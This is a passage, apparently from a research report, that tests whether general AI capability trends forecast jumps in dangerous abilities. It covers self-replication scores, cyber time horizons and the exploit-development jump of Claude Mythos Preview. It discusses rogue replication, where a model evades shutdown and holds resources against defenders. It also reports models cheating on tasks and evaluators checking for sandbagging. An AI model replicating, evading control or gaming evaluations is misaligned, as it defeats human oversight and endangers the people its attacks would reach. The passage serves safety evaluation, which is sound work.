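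AISI's own measure of task length shows the same pattern. The best models completed under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. AISI's replication scores rose over the same period, as one would expect if task length is a coincident indicator.

Forecasters could hardly have used any of this to give an early warning, because before RepliBench appeared, nobody outside AISI could have estimated the horizon at which models pass a given share of its tasks.

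Palisade's scores for five models allow a closer look. One of the five is an imperfect match, because METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version designed for programming, while Palisade tested the ordinary GPT-5.1.

| Model | Release | METR 50% time horizon | Palisade successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 20 min | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 0 of 47 (0%) |
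| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min (Codex-Max) | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (enlarged suite) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

Within the Claude family, both columns rise together, but this relation does not hold across companies. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 but never completed the replication task. It was also ahead at the 80% success rate, with 25 minutes against 20, as *tdko's Shortform* noted at the time.

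A forecaster who knew the first two Claude scores in late 2025 would have seen the odds of success grow nearly in proportion to the horizon. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 3.6-fold and the odds grew 3.3-fold, from 2:34 to 6:31. METR's enlarged suite puts the horizon at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 720 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 2.25 times as long. Even if the forecaster had known the new model's horizon exactly, the same relation would have predicted that the odds would roughly double, for a success rate of about 29%, but they grew 21-fold.

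Two earlier points are a very weak basis for fitting a line, and each rate is uncertain because there were so few successes (the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4 runs from about 2% to 18%). Nobody could have done this calculation at the time either, because Air and colleagues published all of these scores together, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Still, the largest rise in the series was much steeper than the horizon implied.

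Palisade's researchers say the rise closely tracks improvements in autonomous hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. This may well be right for the Claude models, but hacking does little to explain the differences between models. Air and colleagues found that all the models broke into the target at high rates but differed sharply in how often they then installed a working copy.

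### Using the horizon to rule out replication

METR has also used its time horizon to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In August 2025 it concluded that GPT-5, or models developed incrementally from it, were unlikely to pose a risk through "rogue replication", meaning that an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of humans and keeps them despite efforts to shut it down. In its summary of the assessment, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with the horizon of weeks that autonomous replication was estimated to need.

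METR restated that conclusion in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and set out the reasoning in detail. The argument has three steps.

1. Measure the new model. Its horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which was on trend.
2. Project the trend pessimistically. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of growth rates and starting horizons. It moved the starting point back in time, in case OpenAI had had a similar model internally before the release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most ways of doing the calculation would stay below 20 hours.
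3. Compare the projection with what replication would require. METR judged that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail too often to hold on to its resources while fraud investigators and police were looking for it.

Besides measuring the horizon, METR read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and obtained assurances from OpenAI, for example that the company had shared with METR any technique it knew to improve performance drastically. METR also checked how much its own choices affected the result. The horizon would have risen to 3 hours 50 minutes if METR had counted the attempts in which the model cheated as successes, and to 3 hours 28 minutes if it had left out seven faulty tasks, but neither change would have altered the conclusion.

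The third step is the hardest to check because it rests on METR's judgement of how much ability replication takes, not on a replication score. METR had good reasons to think that a horizon overstates practical ability, though they don't show by how much. Its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

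When evaluators use a short horizon in place of a replication test, they don't collect the data needed to check whether a short horizon reliably means that a model can't replicate. The absence of rogue AI systems in the outside world also doesn't show that models can't replicate, because a capable model might not try, or its developer might stop it.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, which was close to METR's worst-case projection two months early, although METR had made that projection only for OpenAI's models. The model also succeeded in 81% of its attempts in Palisade's replication test. This doesn't refute METR, because Palisade's target had no defenders and METR was concerned with agents that have to survive against them. But there is a wide range of abilities between replicating onto an undefended target and surviving against defenders, and neither measurement shows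 where in that range the danger starts.

METR presented the method as provisional. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward but expected that extending the approach as models become more capable would take considerable work. In November, METR added that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months and could not rule out a break in the trend.

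### A censored outcome

To count as an event, a capability jump must cross a level set independently of the results. AI developers used to have such a level for replication. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection. In 2024 Anthropic demoted replication to a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects releases.

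The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no agreement among experts on what combination or level of abilities, including self-replication, would let an AI system escape human control. According to the report, models in February 2026 could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing identity checks.

The result can depend on which level is chosen. METR's score for o3, published on 16 April 2025, was a trend-break warning that stayed open for a year. The table shows the result for that warning if replication were the only hazard.

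| Level | First tested model to reach it | Score for the o3 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself to a machine it can already use | An open model, June 2024 | Too late, so the event is a miss |
| Breaks into a machine and installs a copy at least once | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Hit, about one month ahead |
| Does so in more than half of attempts | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hit, about ten months ahead |
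| Has all four abilities in the 2023 definition | None by February 2026 | False alarm, if none did by mid-April |

An analyst could pick the third row to make general indicators look good, or the first or last row to make them look bad. Nobody had proposed "more than half of attempts" as a danger level before the scores came out, so crossing it doesn't qualify under the rules for events.

Statisticians call the time until an event censored if the exact date of the event is unknown because the data do not show it. For example, if a patient is still alive when a five-year medical trial ends, the researchers know only that the patient survived for more than five years. It would be equally wrong to record a death at five years or to record that the patient will never die.

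Under the 2023 definition, the crossing date for autonomous replication is censored, meaning that any such date falls after the available observations. The problem is worse across the other definitions because researchers disagree about which observation would count as a crossing. General indicators therefore have neither a hit nor a false alarm for replication, and METR's reassurance about GPT-5 cannot count as a success for them.

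## February 2025 to March 2026: predicting cyber scores from general trends

Nobody had forecast a replication score from a general indicator, but Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast a cyberattack score this way, so later results could confirm or refute their forecast. In February 2025 they tried out a forecasting method on past scores, then used it to predict how well AI agents would do on three tests in January 2026. One was Cybench, a hazard test whose 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security specialists attack deliberately vulnerable systems to recover a hidden piece of text.

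### From a release date to a test score

The method predicts general ability from a date, and then a test score from general ability. The first step is a straight line:

general score = c · date + d

The second is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve behind both the time horizon and the ECI:

test score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e · general score + f)))

Pimpale and colleagues estimated c and d only from models that set a new record for general ability, because they wanted to predict the best model of a given month rather than the average one. They estimated e and f from all models, assuming that strong and weak models follow the same curve.

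They tried two general scores, neither of which is specific to a particular hazard. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The other is the first principal component of a set of benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In earlier research, it captured around 80% of that variation.

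Predicting hazard scores from a general score lets a forecaster use data from models that nobody has run on the hazard test. As a rough example, in the published data, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March 2022, had an Elo rating of 1106, and its o1, from December 2024, had 1335. That is a rise of 229 points in 1,008 days. At the same pace, the best model would reach about 1421 on 1 January 2026, 380 days after o1.

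The data include no Cybench score for o1, so the second step uses other models' scores. GPT-3.5 solved 2.5% of the tasks. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a rating of 1284, solved 20%. The log-odds of those scores are −3.66 and −1.39, so each Elo point adds about 0.0128 to the log-odds. A rating of 1421 is 137 points above Claude's, which gives log-odds of 0.37 and a predicted score of 59%. Pimpale and colleagues got 55% by fitting the same two steps to all the models they had tested in one simple set-up.

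### The backtest

Before forecasting, they checked the method on 38 models from a public leaderboard, using six benchmarks that cover instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting the method to all the earlier groups. This procedure, called an expanding window, prevents the fit from using any model newer than the ones it predicts.

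The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best models in each group. An error of 0.095 means predictions typically missed by nine or ten percentage points.

| Starting from | Directly to the test score | Through Elo | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |

When predictions started from release dates, adding a general score cut the error by about a quarter (Elo) or a third (principal component). This is direct evidence that a general indicator can improve on release dates alone, as any such indicator should. But the evidence is thin, because few models in each group set records, and when predictions started from training compute, going through Elo made them much worse. That may be noise, but if so, the improvement over release dates could partly be noise too.

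The backtest also doesn't show that the method can predict hazardous capabilities. All six benchmarks consist of questions or short exercises, and none measures a dangerous ability. The backtest used only publicly downloadable models, so even the best of them were well behind the leading commercial models. Some test windows were as short as two months, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. The leaderboard dates from 2024 but some of the models date from 2023, so someone forecasting during the earliest window would not have had those scores.

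In a second check, the researchers predicted a model's benchmark scores from its own general score instead of its release date. The error was 0.068 with the principal component and 0.080 with Elo, compared with 0.146 with the release date alone. General scores are therefore quite good evidence of what a finished model can do on other tests, as one would expect of a coincident indicator.

### What models scored by January 2026

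For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on Cybench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. Every model used the same simple set-up, with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each attempt was limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The "low-elicitation" forecasts use these runs. The "high-elicitation" forecasts add the best scores from public leaderboards, whatever tools and prompts produced them. The set-up made a large difference on the software bugs, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

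The best Cybench score in the simple set-up was 20%, so both forecasts for January 2026 implied that it would roughly triple in a year. The nearest match for that date is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. According to an update by Peters, a software engineer who studies cyber capabilities, Anthropic reported that the model solved about 82% of its Cybench tasks at the first attempt. Anthropic also reported that the model scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified.

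| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | about 81% |

The high-elicitation forecast is the fairer one to score, because it was meant to predict the best publicly known result and Anthropic used its own set-up. That forecast, based on the general trend, was further off on cyber (16 points too low) than on software (six points too high). Whatever the exact software score, the forecast would have been too low by more on cyber than on software, because even a perfect software score would have been only 13 points above the 87% forecast.

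Anthropic ran only a subset of Cybench, which may have raised the model's score, but probably not by enough to account for the forecast's error. The score on all 40 tasks would fall to 66% only if Anthropic had left out eight tasks and the model would have failed all of them (0.82 × 32/40 = 0.66).

The low-elicitation forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench were both about 27 points too low, which suggests that cyber ability did not diverge from general ability during 2025. The errors differed between the two tests only in the high-elicitation forecasts, and elicitation may explain much of that difference. Pimpale and colleagues noted that far less effort had gone into getting good scores on Cybench than on SWE-bench, so their "high" cyber forecast started from scores that were not very high. They extrapolated their software forecast from a period when elaborate set-ups helped a great deal. The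 UK AI Security Institute found that this advantage was largest in late 2024 and that plain models have since shown signs of catching up.

A change in how models improved better explains the shared error. Almost all the data used for the fit came from models that had improved mainly through larger training runs, before reasoning models became common. The researchers warned that the shift to reasoning models might make their forecasts too conservative, and it probably did.

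The high-elicitation forecast was 66% for January 2026, and the researchers' central estimate for reaching 90% was December 2026. If the forecast follows a smooth curve between those points, it reaches 82% in about July 2026, roughly seven months after Claude Opus 4.5 reached that score.

### Whether the Cybench forecast was a warning

Pimpale and colleagues forecast when AI agents would score 90% on Cybench, a threshold they called an arbitrary marker of strong performance. Their central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The central estimate was 22 months away when they published it, which is too far ahead to count as an extrapolation warning.

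The forecast would have counted as a hit if the level had been 50%. The same smooth curve passes 50% in about August 2025, within twelve months of publication, and a model had passed it by November. But nobody had named 50% as a level of concern, so counting this as a hit would mean choosing the level to suit the forecast.

A score well above the test's earlier trend would also be an event. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that most Cybench scores stayed below 25% through late 2024, before the record reached 82% in November 2025, which seems a reasonable candidate. METR's o3 result of 16 April 2025 was then an open trend-break warning, 222 days before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. But scores probably departed from the old trend sooner. Peters notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had already roughly doubled the Cybench performance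 of the Claude 3 series within six months. Dating the event from that model shortens the lead time to about five months, and an earlier departure would shorten it further.

This counts as an early warning only by a generous standard, under which a break in the general trend is a warning about every hazard. The o3 result gave no reason to expect trouble in cyber rather than elsewhere. The Cybench forecast was specifically about cyber and got the direction right, but it underestimated the speed.

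### How fast cyber time horizons grew

Several researchers applied METR's method to cyber tasks to estimate how quickly the time horizon was doubling. Their estimates range from under five months to almost ten.

| Estimate | Source of human times | Models from | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Mostly AI-assisted estimates | 2019 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Experts' estimates | early 2023 | 50% | about 8 months |
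| AISI, February 2026 | Timed experts for over a third of tasks | late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Study with ten security professionals | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | The same | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The first of these, the self-funded *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), combined 552 tasks from five collections. The tasks ranged from commands that take a second or less to competition problems that took the first successful team up to 25 hours. Each model had one attempt at each task. On the competition problems, it could make 15 or 25 tool calls, depending on the collection. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

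That is about a tenth of what METR was finding for software, and less than a tenth of what AISI found for cyber at the same date, which was over an hour. Peters suspects the human completion times explain much of the gap. The only measured times were "first blood" times, meaning how long the fastest team in a competition took, which also anchored many of the estimates. An elite team may finish in minutes what takes an ordinary professional an hour. If every human time is too short by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, so growth rates are easier to compare across studies than horizons.

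A six-minute horizon did not mean that a model was safe either. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which a low-skilled criminal used Claude to compromise at least 17 organisations. In November it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

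Peters's growth rate has its own problem with the early models. A five-month doubling time means more than 13 doublings over the 67 months from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extrapolated back from six minutes, the trend gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second, far below the shortest task in the collection. The study also has no models between March 2022 and June 2024, so the growth rate depends heavily on assumptions about models that could do almost nothing.

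Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and got a very different starting point from Peters's. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm estimated a time horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2 and roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with 2 million tokens per attempt. The different starting point explains why the firm's long-run doubling time is nearly twice Peters's. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that both 2026 models were above both of the firm's trend lines.

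AISI's revised estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, is the most carefully documented. It uses self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness, the longest of which takes a human expert 12 hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and an 80% success threshold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fitted an exponential curve to the models that were the best of their time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. The estimate is weakest at the top of the scale, where it relies on six tasks of eight hours or more, few of which have human timings.

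AISI added that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded this trend.

### When software growth sped up

METR reported faster growth in software horizons well before AISI revised its cyber estimate. The sequence of publications was as follows.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR: software horizons doubled every 104 days among 2024 models, with low confidence |
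| 16 April 2025 | METR: o3 is significantly above the seven-month software trend |
| 2 July 2025 | Peters: cyber horizons double about every 5 months |
| 14 July 2025 | METR: software horizons have doubled about every 4 months since 2024 |
| 18 December 2025 | AISI: cyber horizons double about every 8 months |
| 29 January 2026 | METR: software horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 |
| Between 5 and 21 May 2026 | AISI: cyber horizons have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |

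Kwa and colleagues were too unsure of the March figure for it to count as a finding. METR had more reason for confidence by July. In its comparison across domains, horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were doubling every two to six months, so a four-month doubling time on METR's own tasks was likely not an outlier. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) repeated that capabilities may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

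AISI made its February estimate about seven months after the July post and published it about ten months after the post. Counting from the o3 result instead, the gaps are about ten and thirteen months. Taken at face value, a general indicator showed an acceleration in ability most of a year before the hazard measure did.

AISI kept its estimate internal from February to May, which accounts for about three of the ten months. That delay mattered to people outside AISI, but it isn't evidence about whether software ability rose before cyber ability. The other seven months depend on which models each group chose to fit.

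AISI's eight-month doubling time for cyber horizons covers early 2023 to mid-2025, and its 4.7-month doubling time starts in late 2024. Both estimates are compatible with slow growth that sped up in late 2024, so the growth rate need not have changed between November 2025 and February 2026. An eight-month doubling time gives 3.5 doublings over the 28 months from March 2023 to July 2025. If horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since September 2024, the last ten of those months would account for 2.1 doublings. That would leave 1.4 doublings for the first 18 months, or one every 13 months.

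Lyptus Research provides a simpler example. From the same set of results, it calculated a doubling time of 9.8 months using all the models and 5.7 months using only those from 2024 onward.

The software and cyber fits should therefore begin at the same time to be comparable. METR's rates below come from its original suite and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), converted from days.

| Models from | Software | Cyber |
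|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 6.5 months | 9.8 (Lyptus), about 5 (Peters) |
| 2023 | 5.4 (original suite), 4.3 (enlarged) | about 8 (AISI) |
| 2024 | 3.6 (original suite), 2.9 (enlarged) | 5.7 (Lyptus) |
| Late 2024, at 80% success | 4.2 | 4.7 (AISI) |

Only the last row compares two series that one group fit in the same way. AISI recalculated METR's software trend from o1-preview onward, leaving out Claude Mythos Preview, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that AISI got for cyber by leaving out one model at a time. The two appear to have grown at about the same pace since late 2024.

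The table can't show whether software or cyber ability sped up first, because the difference between them can arise from the choice of success rate and models. Cyber progress looks slower than software progress in the earlier windows and catches up in the last one, as it would if software had sped up first. But half of the catching up comes from the software doubling time, which lengthens from 2.9 months to 4.2 as the success rate and the set of models change. METR did not conclude that software progress had slowed.

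METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in March 2026 lowered METR's 50% time horizons for recent models by up to 20%, and those for older models by less. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling. Spread over two years of growth at the 2024 rate, it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only about 4%. The correction matters more for a forecast that starts from the latest model.

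### A shared cause, and a cyber estimate that came first

Peters's study further weakens the case for a software lead. It appeared on 2 July 2025, twelve days before METR's post, and its growth rate for cyber horizons was close to AISI's later estimate. Anyone who wanted to know that rate could have used a cyber measurement.

It is unclear whether they should have trusted it. The study's five-month rate may be close to AISI's recent figure only by luck, because it covers the whole period since 2019, for which Lyptus Research later found a rate of 9.8 months.

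The pattern makes sense if both abilities sped up for the same reason. In the online discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a participant who works with METR's code suggested that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, was speeding up progress on well-defined tasks. They expected horizons to double every three to four months on tasks with automatic scoring, and to keep doubling every seven months on more realistic work. Capture-the-flag problems are scored automatically by checking whether the agent submitted the right text. If this explanation is right, software and cyber horizons would start growing faster at the same time, so the software horizon would reflect current cyber ability rather than predict it. METR's own suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, which slightly strengthens the relation between the two horizons.

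The same participant's forecast of the general indicator held up well. Starting from o3's horizon of about 1.5 hours, a 3.5-month doubling time would bring the horizon to 16 hours in 12 months, beyond what METR's tasks could measure. METR's notice about results above 16 hours came on 8 May 2026, just under 13 months after o3's release. Extrapolating the indicator was feasible, but using it to forecast a hazard required hazard scores. In July 2025, METR still listed tests of dangerous capabilities, such as CVE-Bench for cyber, among possible future experiments.

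METR's earlier publication would still have been a useful correction to AISI's official cyber estimate, which AISI itself called an upper bound on the doubling time. Someone who relied on AISI's report in December 2025 would have expected cyber horizons to grow 2.8-fold over a year. METR's four-month doubling time for software would have suggested eightfold growth, which is closer on a logarithmic scale to the 5.9-fold growth implied by AISI's revised rate. METR's rate would not have been a warning under the rules, because a growth rate alone doesn't give a date for an event.

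### How much the token limit changes the answer

Differences in computing budget can easily shift a model's measured time horizon by more than the lead in question. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.76 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's estimate of the recent rate, which is as long as the interval between METR's July post and the publication of AISI's estimate.

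The studies compared here set different token limits. METR has tried to give models enough tokens for their performance to level off. In the discussion of o3, one participant pointed out that METR had allowed o3 up to 16 million tokens on most tasks but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2 million. A METR employee replied that the 2 million limit was meant to be generous and that a higher one would probably not have helped much.

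AISI keeps its limit low because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated, and keeps it constant so that models from different years can be compared. This probably understates growth, since AISI finds that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits. The gap between software (4.2 months) and cyber (4.7 months) may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest, or reversed.

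Even a fixed token limit does not hold effort constant, because agents can become more efficient in using tokens. After two weeks of work on the software around one model, AISI needed 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate on a set of cyber tasks.

Longer exercises give similar results. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so any single figure for cyber ability depends partly on the token limit chosen.

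### Cyber scores that rose while the horizon stayed on trend

Measures that grow at similar average rates can still change by very different amounts between one release and the next. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the time horizon rose by only 18%, which was on trend.

OpenAI's cyber scores rose much more over the same three months. On CVE-Bench, which uses real weaknesses in web applications, the success rate rose from 40% to 80%, according to the figures Peters collected. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag problems, it rose from 27% to 76%. The odds of success grew sixfold on the first test and more than eightfold on the second.

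The comparison is limited because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialised version, OpenAI may have improved its test set-up between the two releases, and METR's interval is wide enough that the true horizon could have grown much more than 18%. Still, a reader who had only METR's result, published on 19 November 2025, would have had no reason to suspect that cyber scores had doubled or nearly tripled since August. The o3 trend-break warning was still open, so it would count as a hit under the scoring rules if these rises qualified as events.

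## April 2026: the jump in exploit development with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, largely because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source projects access through Project Glasswing, for cybersecurity work only. By then METR had been publishing time horizons for a year, and the Epoch Capabilities Index covered well over a hundred models. Both indicators therefore existed early enough to give a warning, unlike in the virology case.

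### Two versions under one name

AISI first tested an early version of the model on capture-the-flag problems and on two cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must complete a long series of steps to reach a fixed goal, such as taking over the whole network. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the early version solved 73% of the expert-level problems. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The early version reached the goal in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The early version never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower".

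Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI published these results on 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in none.

The difference between six and three successes in ten attempts each could easily be due to chance. A first completion still counts as an event, because AISI set the goal when it built the range, before any model had reached it. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the event is weak evidence about attacks on well-defended systems.

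The model also scored well above the earlier trend in cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, built in much the same way as the general index. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the linear trend since early 2025 would predict, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval from 1 to 5.

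These figures are for the version that Anthropic's partners received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5.

### Exploiting weaknesses and finding them

Much of the lead on the Cyber-ECI comes from four sources: AISI's ranges, Anthropic's test on financial contracts that run as software, and two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI had to make some judgements to use them. For example, it treated 65% as the highest achievable score on ExploitGym because the benchmark's designers privately estimated that only 60% to 70% of the weaknesses could be exploited in the required way. Any ceiling of 50% or more would have given much the same result.

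Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar jump on a test built from already repaired weaknesses in the Firefox browser. Each model had 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, with some of the browser's defences removed. In earlier work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview did so reliably. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts were not fully independent. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models.

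Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. It found no benchmark hard enough to distinguish the best models on this skill, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, and organisations that search more will find more vulnerabilities even with the same tool.

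The curl software was a harder test because it had been heavily audited and AI scanners had already checked it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which weaknesses matter.

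The jump was therefore in exploit development. If earlier models could already find most of these weaknesses, they gained that ability before anyone had a good test for it, much as they did with virology troubleshooting.

### The case that the model was near trend

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, found almost no jump. It fitted a trend to each public cyber benchmark and pooled the results. The median estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. The 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months, just below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

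Most of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between the two versions. The pooled estimate used AISI's April results, which came from the early version, and Epoch AI agrees that this version was about as good as GPT-5.5. The estimate also left out ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which the April version had a large lead.

The strongest benchmark evidence against a jump came from CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as a good test that still has room for higher scores. Epoch AI suspects it is essentially saturated, because its instructions don't make clear that a model must exploit one particular vulnerability. If so, a much stronger model would have scored about the same.

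Two of the objections are valid. First, Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt at The Last Ones, so the first full completion makes the change look more abrupt than it was. Second, analysts usually date a model from the day anyone can use it, but they dated Mythos Preview from its announcement to a restricted group. If it had gone on general release two months later with the same abilities, its lead on the Cyber-ECI would have been about five months instead of seven. That is still a jump, but the low end of the interval would be only about one month.

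### What the trends predicted for April

AISI's time horizon for cyber tasks offers a check on how surprising the model was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and the announcement of Mythos Preview came about 6¼ months later. Extending the horizon at AISI's two doubling times gives:

16 · 2^(6.25/8) ≈ 28 minutes

16 · 2^(6.25/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks estimated at eight hours or more, AISI reports, on every attempt and within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. Eight hours is 12 times the faster forecast and 17 times the slower one. The horizon would have had to double 4.9 times to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours, which it would have done around the end of August 2027 at the faster rate and around the start of 2029 at the slower rate.

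This calculation is rough, because a perfect record on six long tasks does not determine where the fitted curve crosses 80%, and AISI's own upper error bars for the two models are very large. Errors in the estimated task lengths are unlikely to close the gap. If experts really needed only two hours for the eight-hour tasks, the model would still be at three times the faster forecast. The calculation also leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it counts any gains those models had already made as part of Mythos Preview's.

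A forecaster in March 2026 would have had only the eight-month rate, because AISI had not yet published the faster one. Neither rate could have produced a warning under the rules, since both extend the hazard's own trend. The calculation does show that even a forecaster using a direct measure of cyber ability would have expected far less than the jump that occurred.

A forecaster might have done better with METR's software horizon. The simplest assumption is that a model will complete a 20-hour range about half the time once its software horizon reaches 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. At the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026, horizons would reach 20 hours between May and December 2026. These dates all fall within twelve months of METR's publication, so on this assumption the forecast would have been an extrapolation warning,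 though a slightly late one.

Nothing available at the time supported the assumption that cyber and software horizons were equal. Peters had found cyber horizons about a tenth as long as software horizons. At that ratio, a model would need a 200-hour software horizon to reach a 20-hour cyber horizon, which moves the forecast to between March 2027 and September 2028. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 also contradict the assumption. METR's curve for that model, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, implies a 42% chance of completing a 20-hour task. The model failed to complete The Last Ones in all ten attempts, which would happen less than 1% of the time if its chance were 42% (0.58^10 ≈ 0.004). Nobody published a forecast of this kind, and a reconstruction that depends so heavily on one unsupported guess should not count as a warning.

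### METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6

The most promising candidate for a trend-break warning appeared on 20 February 2026, 46 days before the announcement. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New Benchmark*. On 3 March, METR corrected the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

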